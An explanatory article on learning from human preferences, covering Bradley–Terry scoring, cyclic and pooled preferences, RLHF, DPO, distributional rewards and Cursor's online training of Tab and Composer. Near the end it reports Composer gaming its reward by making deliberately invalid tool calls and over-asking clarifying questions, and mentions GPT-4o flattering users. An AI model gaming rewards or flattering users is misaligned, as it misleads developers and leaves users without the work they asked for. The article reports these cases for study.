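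| Email | Brevity | Warmth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Each time she compares two emails, she happens to have one of the three features in mind and picks the email that is better on it. A beats B two times out of three because it is shorter and clearer. B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. The Bradley–Terry model fails here because it gives each email only one score. All three scores come out equal, so the model predicts an even split for every pair, as if she had no preference, even though each pair has a clear favourite.

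No scores can work, as is easiest to see in log-odds. If scores exist, the log-odds of A over B are u_A − u_B, those of B over C are u_B − u_C, and those of C over A are u_C − u_A. These add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the example, each of the log-odds is log 2, so the sum is 2.08 rather than zero.

Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared drafts, scores exist that reproduce all the probabilities. One can set any draft's score to 0 and find the others by adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons. Every chain gives the same answer because the sums around cycles are zero. Three drafts have three pair probabilities but only two independent score differences, so scores exist only if one sum is zero. With ten drafts, 36 such conditions must hold.

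Scores can fail to represent preferences even when there is no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by the same margin, the order is clear, but scores would require A to beat C by a wider margin. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits any table of pair preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part, which may be too small to change the order.

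Developers fit scores to people's choices even when no single score explains them. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), training then finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to show.

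The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores can rank the wrong draft first. Xing constructs an example, shown here with numbers filled in. People pick email A over B 55% of the time and over C 55% of the time, but they pick B over C 73% of the time. After 100 comparisons of each pair, A has 110 wins and B has 118. When all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of total wins, so B ranks first even though people pick A over B more often than not. Xing explains this by differences in attention. B's advantage over C may be obvious at a glance, while A's larger advantage over C takes careful reading to notice.

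### Do people really have cyclic preferences?

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) how a person with steady habits could make choices that form a cycle. He used gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Some participants took the larger prize when the chances were close, but took the better chance when the difference was large. The same could happen with emails of 40, 60 and 80 words, each a little warmer than the last. A woman who ignores a difference of 20 words picks the 60-word email over the 40-word one and the 80-word email over the 60-word one, but then picks the 40-word email over the 80-word one. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern beforehand, so his experiment shows that such cycles can happen, but not that they are common.

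Most measured rates of cyclic preferences among generated texts come from AI judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had models compare long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama 4 and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same paper assembles 1.3 million human judgments but gives no cycle rate for people. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so a low rate per triple can still produce cycles in many documents.

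How often a person's picks form a cycle is weak evidence against scores, because noise also produces cycles. If the woman's utilities for three emails are 1, 0.5 and 0, and she compares each pair once, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a cycle 21% of the time. The direction of the cycles is more informative, because under the model the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse. In the brevity, warmth and clarity example, it is eight times as likely. A developer needs repeated comparisons of the same drafts to detect this difference, and ordinary products rarely collect them.

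Xing found evidence of cyclic preferences in human votes on Arena, where the cyclic part of the log-odds was larger than sampling noise would produce. But the votes come from many people, and pooling them can create a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions about how rankings vary, that the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This result is about group preferences, so it gives no reason to think that one person's choices are cyclic.

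Some researchers treat cycles as errors. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses them to measure how consistent an annotator is, but assumes that the annotator applies one fixed criterion, such as grammar. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) removes cycles from AI judges' comparisons and gets better results when ranking and training models. It takes this as a sign that most cycles were noise, but results could improve on average even if some of the discarded cycles reflected real preferences.

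### Learning without a single score

One way to account for cycles is to use several sets of scores instead of one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for choices made by AI models, treating a cycle as a mixture of orderings that are each consistent on their own. For the woman's emails, the orderings would be by brevity, warmth and clarity.

A general preference model takes a request and two drafts and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first, without scoring either draft. It can represent any table of pair probabilities, including a cycle, but it doesn't identify a best draft, so the developer needs another goal for training.

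Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, take that goal from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, each policy writes a draft, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's draft. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching. For the three emails in the cycle, the equilibrium policy writes each one a third of the time, as in rock–paper–scissors. If a reward model gives the three emails equal scores, every mixture earns the same reward, even a policy that always writes A and loses to C two times out of three. In Xing's example, where A narrowly beats both rivals but B has the higher score, the equilibrium policy always writes A.

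During training, the language model writes one draft and an opponent writes another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. The opponent is a blend of the language model's current version and the version training started from, and a penalty keeps the model close to that starting version. Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries, with a large AI model as the judge. One of their versions beat an ordinary RLHF model in about 60% of comparisons, but they warn that the two methods relied on different learned models and that the experiment was not meant to show that either method was better. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later identified a possible instability when a model trains against itself, and proposed a more stable procedure.

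Tests on cyclic data have used cycles that researchers built. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) made them from ratings of the same answers by switching the criterion from one pair to the next, such as from honesty to helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used similar data to test a model that combines scores with a cyclic part. These experiments show that the models can learn cycles, but not that people's picks contain enough of them to matter.

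The case for keeping one score is strongest on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that general preference models and other flexible alternatives reduced the average prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than plain scores on unseen pairs of models. Correcting for related models hardly changed the leaderboard. But Arena's scores average each model's results over many prompts, which could hide a cycle among three drafts of one email.

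A general preference model is also hard to fit to one person, because she may never compare the same two drafts twice. Without other people's data, her few picks are not enough to estimate a separate probability for every pair. A mixed policy would not suit her very well either. If she sometimes wants brevity, sometimes warmth and sometimes clarity, a system that writes each kind of email a third of the time will often write the wrong one. It could instead find out with one question which of the three matters to her today.

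## Training a model on many people's choices

Developers who train on pooled picks usually fit a single score to them, even though no single score explains every case. As in InstructGPT, they first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then optimise the policy against it. The woman's click becomes one row of data containing the request, the email she chose and the email she rejected.

### Fitting the reward model

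A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model that can already do the task. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a model that could summarise posts from the forum site Reddit and added a final layer that outputs a single number for each post and summary. The new layer starts with random values, so the first scores mean nothing. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores predict the recorded picks badly. For one comparison the loss is:

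loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, so σ(…) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the pick the person made. Minimising the total loss is again maximum likelihood, but a network now computes the scores instead of storing a separate number for each draft.

Suppose the reward model scores the short email 0.2 and the long one 0.7, and the woman picks the short one. The gap is −0.5, the predicted probability of her pick is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. The derivative of the loss is −0.62 with respect to the chosen score and +0.62 with respect to the rejected one (0.62 is 1 minus the predicted probability). Training moves against the derivative, so if it could change the scores directly, a step of size 1 would raise the short email's score to 0.82 and lower the long one's to 0.08. The predicted probability of her pick would then rise to 0.68,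 and the loss would fall to 0.39.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the pick | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In practice, training changes the network's parameters in much smaller steps. The network uses the same parameters to score every draft, so her pick also shifts the scores of emails that nobody has compared. These shared parameters let a reward model score new drafts.

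The picks to which the model gave the lowest probability have the most influence on training, and some of them are mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes in their 2017 work on robots and Atari games by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability of a pick then never falls below 5%. If a person picks a draft that scores 10 below its rival, the loss is 3 instead of 10, and the pick barely changes the scores.

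### From robots to InstructGPT

In that 2017 system, people kept comparing clips while the policy and the reward model were learning. With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across the simulated robot tasks.

However, the researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the start, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

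Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries, collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining between batches. They released a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

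The researchers trained their labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers, who had written the definition of a good summary, agreed with each other on 73%.

InstructGPT followed in 2022 and made each labeler's time go further. Labelers ranked between four and nine drafts per prompt, and the developers turned each ranking into all the pairs it contains. A ranking of *K* drafts contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four drafts and 36 for nine. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated, and that the reward model overfits if the developer shuffles them into the dataset as if they were separate. InstructGPT's developers instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaged their losses:

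loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log σ(r(higher-ranked) − r(lower-ranked))

A prompt with nine drafts then counts as much as a prompt with four, so larger sets of drafts no longer gain extra weight when rankings are split into pairs. The method still treats the pairs within a ranking as if their noise were independent.

### Optimising the policy, and the penalty for drifting

In the reinforcement learning stage, Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score *r* as the reward. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

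R = r − β × log(π(draft) / π_start(draft))

π is the current policy's probability of writing the draft, π_start is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a draft ten times as likely as it was, the penalty on that draft is 2.3 × β. Averaged over the policy's drafts, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

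The penalty discourages the policy from writing the same kind of draft every time. It also keeps the drafts close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues tested weaker penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

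An example with only two possible drafts shows the effect of β. Suppose the starting model writes a short email 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and the short email's score is higher by 1. The best policy writes the short email 40% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 0.5, and 99.98% if β is 0.1. A score gap of 1 means that 73% of picks went to the short email, so with a weak penalty the policy almost never writes the long email, even though it got 27% of picks.

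These percentages come from an exact solution. For each request, the policy with the highest average value of R is:

π*(draft) = π_start(draft) × exp(r(draft)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this policy into the objective shows why it is the best one. The average of R for any policy π is β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π*.

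Even with this solution, training is not trivial, because Z is a sum over every possible draft, and a language model could write too many different emails for anyone to compute that sum.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) found a way to use the solution without computing Z. The method, known as DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which takes four steps:

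1. Start from the best policy for the penalised objective, π* = π_start × exp(r/β) / Z.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the score: r = β log(π*/π_start) + β log Z.
3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two scores. Both drafts answer the same request, so both scores contain the same β log Z, and it cancels.
4. Replace π* with the policy being trained, and minimise the same loss as before.

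The result is:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_start(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)))

The reward model is eliminated at step 3, when Z cancels. Only the probabilities of the two drafts remain, which a language model can compute directly. A draft's score is implicit in how much more likely training has made it.

In the two-email example with β = 1, if training raises the short email's probability from 20% to 40% and lowers the long one's from 80% to 60%, the implied score gap is log(0.4/0.2) − log(0.6/0.8), or 0.98. This is almost exactly the gap of 1 for which 40% was the best policy, so the two methods give the same result.

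DPO is much simpler than existing RLHF methods, and the 2023 paper reported similar or better results. But its loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both drafts become less likely, as long as the rejected draft's probability falls by a larger factor. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2025) mentions a later variant that adds a penalty to prevent this.

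The equivalence with RLHF also assumes that the policy can take any probabilities, but a real network can produce only some distributions. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO then finds the nearest reward that the network can express, and which reward is nearest depends on the comparisons in the dataset. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods also optimise for different goals when the starting model favours the rejected draft too strongly for the reward to overcome. In a test with Llama 3 8B Instruct, this was true of 45.5% of pairs.

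A third difficulty is that ordinary DPO trains on recorded drafts from an earlier model, not on the new policy's own drafts. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) finds that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model becomes weak once the policy has moved far from it. Christiano's Pong player had a similar problem because its reward was fitted only to early behaviour.

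### What developers have kept and replaced

Researchers still use both routes. The 2025 paper on misspecification calls the two-stage method, with a separate reward model, the standard one, and *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) studies RLHF and DPO side by side. Both methods still use the comparisons, the logistic loss and the reference to a starting model. These research papers are only weak evidence of how companies train commercial chatbots.

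The reinforcement learning algorithm has been easier to replace. Christiano's team used two older methods, and Stiennon's used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm from 1992. Their version of REINFORCE writes four drafts for each prompt and compares each draft's reward with the average of the other three. They started from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts whose answers are judged by an AI. The model scored 85.0 after training with REINFORCE, 58.6 with PPO and about 53 with each of three versions of DPO.

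Wang and colleagues credit this to online training, in which the reward model scores the policy's new drafts. The result comes from one experiment, and the REINFORCE model also wrote noticeably longer answers, so its lead over DPO may be smaller for human readers.

AI models have also taken over some of the labelling. Bansal and colleagues paid about $100 for 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT and $720 for human judgments on 2,000 comparisons, so each human-judged comparison cost about 180 times as much. On pairs of answers to the same request, two people agreed about 70% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 72% of the time on helpfulness and 63% on summaries. It was therefore a reasonable substitute for a typical annotator on helpfulness but a worse one on summaries. A particular user's preferences may still differ from a typical annotator's.

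### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues showed that when no set of scores could have generated the picks, training finds the closest fit. This fit has the lowest average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of a pick, with each pair of drafts weighted by how often people compared it. The loss equals this weighted average plus a constant.

How often each pair is compared can determine which draft scores highest. In Xing's example, people narrowly prefer email A to both B and C but clearly prefer B to C. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. If the developer shows A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores become 0.65, 0.50 and 0, which puts A above B even though nobody's preferences have changed. A policy trained on the new scores would favour A instead of B.

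More data does not correct this kind of error. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, the predicted probabilities after 131,072 comparisons were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when picks followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The scores were converging on the same values in both cases, but no scores could give the right probabilities for picks that did not follow the model.

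According to the same paper, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each request, the winning and losing drafts are statistically independent, as if they came from two separate generators. A draft's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The condition fails badly when one draft is an edited version of the other, as it would if a developer logged the woman's edited email as the winner over the original.

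The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model works on new requests. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions and answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was 82% accurate, the one trained on SHP was 78% accurate, and the two trained on datasets with many safety comparisons were 74% and 75% accurate. SHP had the smallest score gaps between paired answers, which normally makes learning harder, but its comparisons covered more of the differences that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

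### When people want different things

Pooled training also runs into trouble when every person has consistent preferences but people differ from each other. Suppose 60% of users prefer the short email by 3 units of utility. The other 40% come from families in which a blunt refusal would cause lasting offence, and they prefer the long email by 10 units. With the usual noise, the share of picks that go to the short email is:

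0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) = 0.57

The reward model therefore scores the short email higher, by log(0.57/0.43), or 0.29. But the long email has the higher average utility, by 2.2, because the short one gains 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and loses 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Optimisation then widens the majority's advantage. If the starting model writes the two emails equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the short email 95% of the time.

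Better statistics would not help much here, because picks barely reflect how strongly the minority feels. If the minority preferred the long email by only 4 units, the short email would get 58% of picks instead of 57%, and its average utility would be 0.2 higher than the long email's. The picks therefore differ by less than one percentage point between a case where the long email is much better on average and one where the short email is slightly better.

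Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a pick but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the pick. When hidden context is present, no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank drafts by average utility, even with unlimited data.

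Whether the long email is better depends on adding up different people's utilities, and a serious objection to doing that is that picks don't determine the unit of each person's utility. Suppose we measure the minority's utilities in a unit ten times as large, so that they prefer the long email by 1, with noise a tenth as big. They would make exactly the same picks, but the average would now favour the short email by 1.4. The developer could choose units that make everybody's noise the same size, but then people who read carefully would count for more than people who read carelessly, which is hard to defend.

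People nevertheless often compare each other's gains and losses, using information other than clicks. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so training on their picks makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Reading a paragraph about the grants takes a wealthier student a few seconds, while missing it may leave a poorer student unable to see how to afford college. Most people would agree that these losses can be compared. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to favour whoever has the most extreme preferences, so average utility isn't a safe default either.

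### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks drafts by their Borda count rather than by their average utility. In a Borda count election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns points for every rival placed below it. A draft's Borda count is its average probability of being picked over another draft. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any draft any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

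The rule can produce surprising winners. Suppose the menu also includes a clumsy version of the long email, and nobody's picks are noisy:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | short | long | clumsy |
| 40% | long | clumsy | short |

The short email beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The long email beats the short one 40% of the time and the clumsy one every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model ranks the long email first, although most people prefer the short one to each of the others. Without the clumsy email, the short one would rank first. A model that generates many clumsy long emails can therefore raise the score of good long emails.

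In this example the Borda count gives some weight to the minority, who rank the short email last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a draft with the draft's percentile in that person's ranking of all the drafts, and then averages the percentiles. Everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, so the rule never has to compare one person's units with another's. But it gives little extra weight to a draft that somebody finds disastrous compared with one that they merely dislike.

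Borda counts also reward dishonest voting. If the 60% claimed to prefer the clumsy email to the long one, the long email's count would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and the short email would win. One annotator among many would gain little from this, but an organised group might gain more.

Pooled training ranks drafts by average utility when people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every draft. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreement about particular drafts, such as those with a blunt tone or advice about grants, does not.

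### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a *distributional reward model*, which predicts a range of utilities for each draft instead of one score. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each draft, and the loss for a comparison is:

loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a value. The formula is Thurstone's law with the correlation set to zero and a separate spread for each draft. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed utility levels, so the distribution can have two peaks.

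The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain however many comparisons the developer collects. In a test, the models' estimates of how much variation in utility came from hidden context were higher for a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons than for either kind alone.

A developer can use the spread to be cautious. Suppose one email has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary policy would favour the first. But if both distributions are normal, the first email's utility is below −2.6 in a tenth of cases, while the second's is below 0.4 equally often. A developer who wants to avoid upsetting anyone badly would choose the second.

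Distributional models still miss correlations between the utilities of the two drafts, because the loss treats those utilities as independent. In the 60/40 example, the people who value the short email most value the long one least. A distributional model can capture that both emails divide opinion, but not that they divide the same people in opposite directions, and it cannot predict which email the woman wants.

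### Comparisons or ratings

Some developers train reward models on ratings instead. The network predicts the rating a person gave to a single draft, and training minimises the squared error. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this converges on the average utility when there is hidden context, provided people report their utilities. Annotators usually report a number from 1 to 5, so somebody who prefers the long email by 10 units may be unable to record that difference.

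Wang and colleagues ran the first direct comparison on matched data. Their annotators rated each of two answers, then chose between them and marked the preference as slight, ordinary or strong. The researchers trained reward models on one kind of label or the other and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a model scores the better of two answers higher:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
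|---|---|
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

A further adjustment raised the combined model's score to 94.1. Training on ratings and training on comparisons worked about equally well once training used the strength of each preference, which the ordinary loss ignores. Combining them probably helped because the two kinds of label contain different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time.

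A model trained on ratings scores answers on the annotators' scale, shifted to run from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can set a minimum acceptable score. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which could only be meaningfully compared with scores for other answers to the same prompt.

Neither model learned much about disagreement. Between three and five annotators usually judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. They then removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and later the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. These steps raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. Such filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but if it reflects different tastes, the filtering removes much of the evidence for them from the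 training data.

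## Accepting, editing and ignoring suggestions in working products

Only 1–3% of users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). But everyone who receives a draft responds to it in some way, even if only by ignoring it. The woman who picked the short email also deleted a word from it before sending it. A system that logs the deletion can treat it as a second choice, of the email without the word over the email with it.

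### The implied menu

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general account of such acts. They wrote about robots, but the idea carries over to text. Anyone who responds to a machine could have responded differently, so the response is a pick from a menu, even if nobody displayed that menu. To learn from it, a system needs a list of the things the person could have done. It also needs to know what each of them would have led to, because people care about results and not about keystrokes. The probability of an act is then:

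P(act) = exp(β × r(act)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over the implied menu

Here r is the value of the result, and β measures how reliably the person picks better results over worse ones. If utility is β × r, this is Luce's formula again.

Most rows of the following table adapt examples that Jeon and colleagues give for robots:

| What the person does | Implied menu |
|---|---|
| Accepts a suggestion | The suggestion, or typing on without it |
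| Edits a draft | The draft as it stood, or the edited text |
| Complains and gets a new answer | The answer before the complaint, or the answer after it |
| Stops an answer halfway | The half-written answer, or the finished one |
| Gives a thumbs-down | The answer, or the one the person expected |
| Writes the text alone | Any text the person could have written |

The same act can be read as a choice from different sets of options. When the woman deletes "terribly" from "terribly sorry", the cautious reading is that she prefers the email without the word. A bolder reading is that she chose among all the edits she could have made, so she also decided against adding a compliment. The bolder reading infers more about her preferences from the same edit, but it assumes she thought of adding a compliment.

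The kind of response a person chooses can also be evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues point out that somebody who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it. Likewise, the woman could have thrown the email away or asked for another one, but she only deleted a word, which suggests that the rest was close to what she wanted.

### Assuming the wrong menu

When the menu of options is implied, the system may guess it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

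This mistake is easy to make with drafts. Suppose the woman asks for a refusal and gets a gushing, page-long email. She presses the button for another answer, and the chatbot writes three emails (short, medium and long) but shows her only the long one, which she sends. She has chosen the shorter of the two emails she saw. But if the log omits the page-long email and lists all three from the second attempt, she seems to have chosen the longest.

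Suppose the system starts out thinking it equally likely that she likes brevity or length. If she likes brevity, the four emails have utilities of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, from shortest to longest. If she likes length, the utilities are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. After she sends the long email, the system's conclusion depends on the menu it assumes:

| Assumed menu | Probability that she likes brevity |
|---|---|
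| Long and page-long (the real menu) | 62% |
| Short, medium and long | 27% |
| All four | 38% |

With the second menu, the system reaches the opposite of the correct conclusion. Adding the page-long email reduces the error, but the system still favours the wrong conclusion because it counts two short emails she never saw as rejected.

Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where a robot learned from the routes a simulated person chose across small grids with patches of lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost when it assumed the wrong menu of options for the person. In the two most relevant conditions, the best route was on the robot's assumed menu but not on the person's actual one. When the assumed menu had all the person's options plus some extras, the average loss was 0.23. When it had extras but lacked some of the person's options, the average loss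 was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The median loss was zero in both conditions, so assuming the wrong menu usually did no harm, though it occasionally caused a large loss.

They suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming that a person chose from a large set of options. That makes sense for a robot that has to guess which options the person considered. The developer of a writing tool can do better by logging which drafts were on the screen, although the log still doesn't show which ones the person read.

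### Accepting code suggestions in Cursor

Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by doing something else. The model behind the feature handles over 400 million requests a day, according to a post on the company's blog, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

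Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jain explains the approach with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is therefore positive only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and -0.15 for one with a 10% chance. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

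The threshold reflects the developer's judgment of how much a rejected suggestion bothers people. With these rewards, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. A developer who thought interruptions were worse could use rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. At a 25% chance of acceptance, the suggestion's utility to the programmer is 1.10 lower than that of typing on. The model still shows suggestions at that level because the penalty for a rejection is small.

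Training uses a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that rests on this formula:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(suggestion))

π(suggestion) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion for the code in front of it. The average on the right has to come from suggestions made by the current model. After an update, the model makes different suggestions with different probabilities, and the old log shows how programmers reacted to its predecessor. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. According to Jain, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

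In September 2025 Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher accept rate. The post doesn't describe how the company compared the two models. If 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01) and had to ignore far fewer. That improvement comes from better timing at least as much as from predicting what programmers like.

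### From single suggestions to a coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. It runs a set of tests on each new version before release to check that it hasn't become worse.

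The company reported these changes from A/B testing, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Again, these are Cursor's own figures, and it gave no margins of error. The first measure implies a choice between keeping an edit and undoing it, and the second a choice between complaining and carrying on. But an edit can persist because nobody read it, and a user may complain less simply because the answers arrive faster. People's behaviour can also differ from their stated choices, as PRISM-X, an experiment described in the next section, found.

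Composer also learned two ways to cheat during training. One arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call (a broken request to read a file or run a command). A discarded example could never earn a negative reward, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

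Both exploits depended on an option that carried no penalty. Tab's reward includes such an option on purpose, because a feature that interrupts people should often show nothing, whereas a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it fixed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done notice when the agent fails. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet. It failed twice here, and also in 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

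### Drafts that nobody saw

When Tab shows no suggestion, it also gets no feedback on the one it withheld. Suppose the model estimates a 20% chance of acceptance for some kind of suggestion when the true chance is 40%. Showing these suggestions would bring an average reward of 0.15 each, but the model's estimate implies an average of -0.05, so it withholds them. Policy gradient training involves some randomness, so a few may still appear. But the less often they appear, the less evidence there is to correct the estimate.

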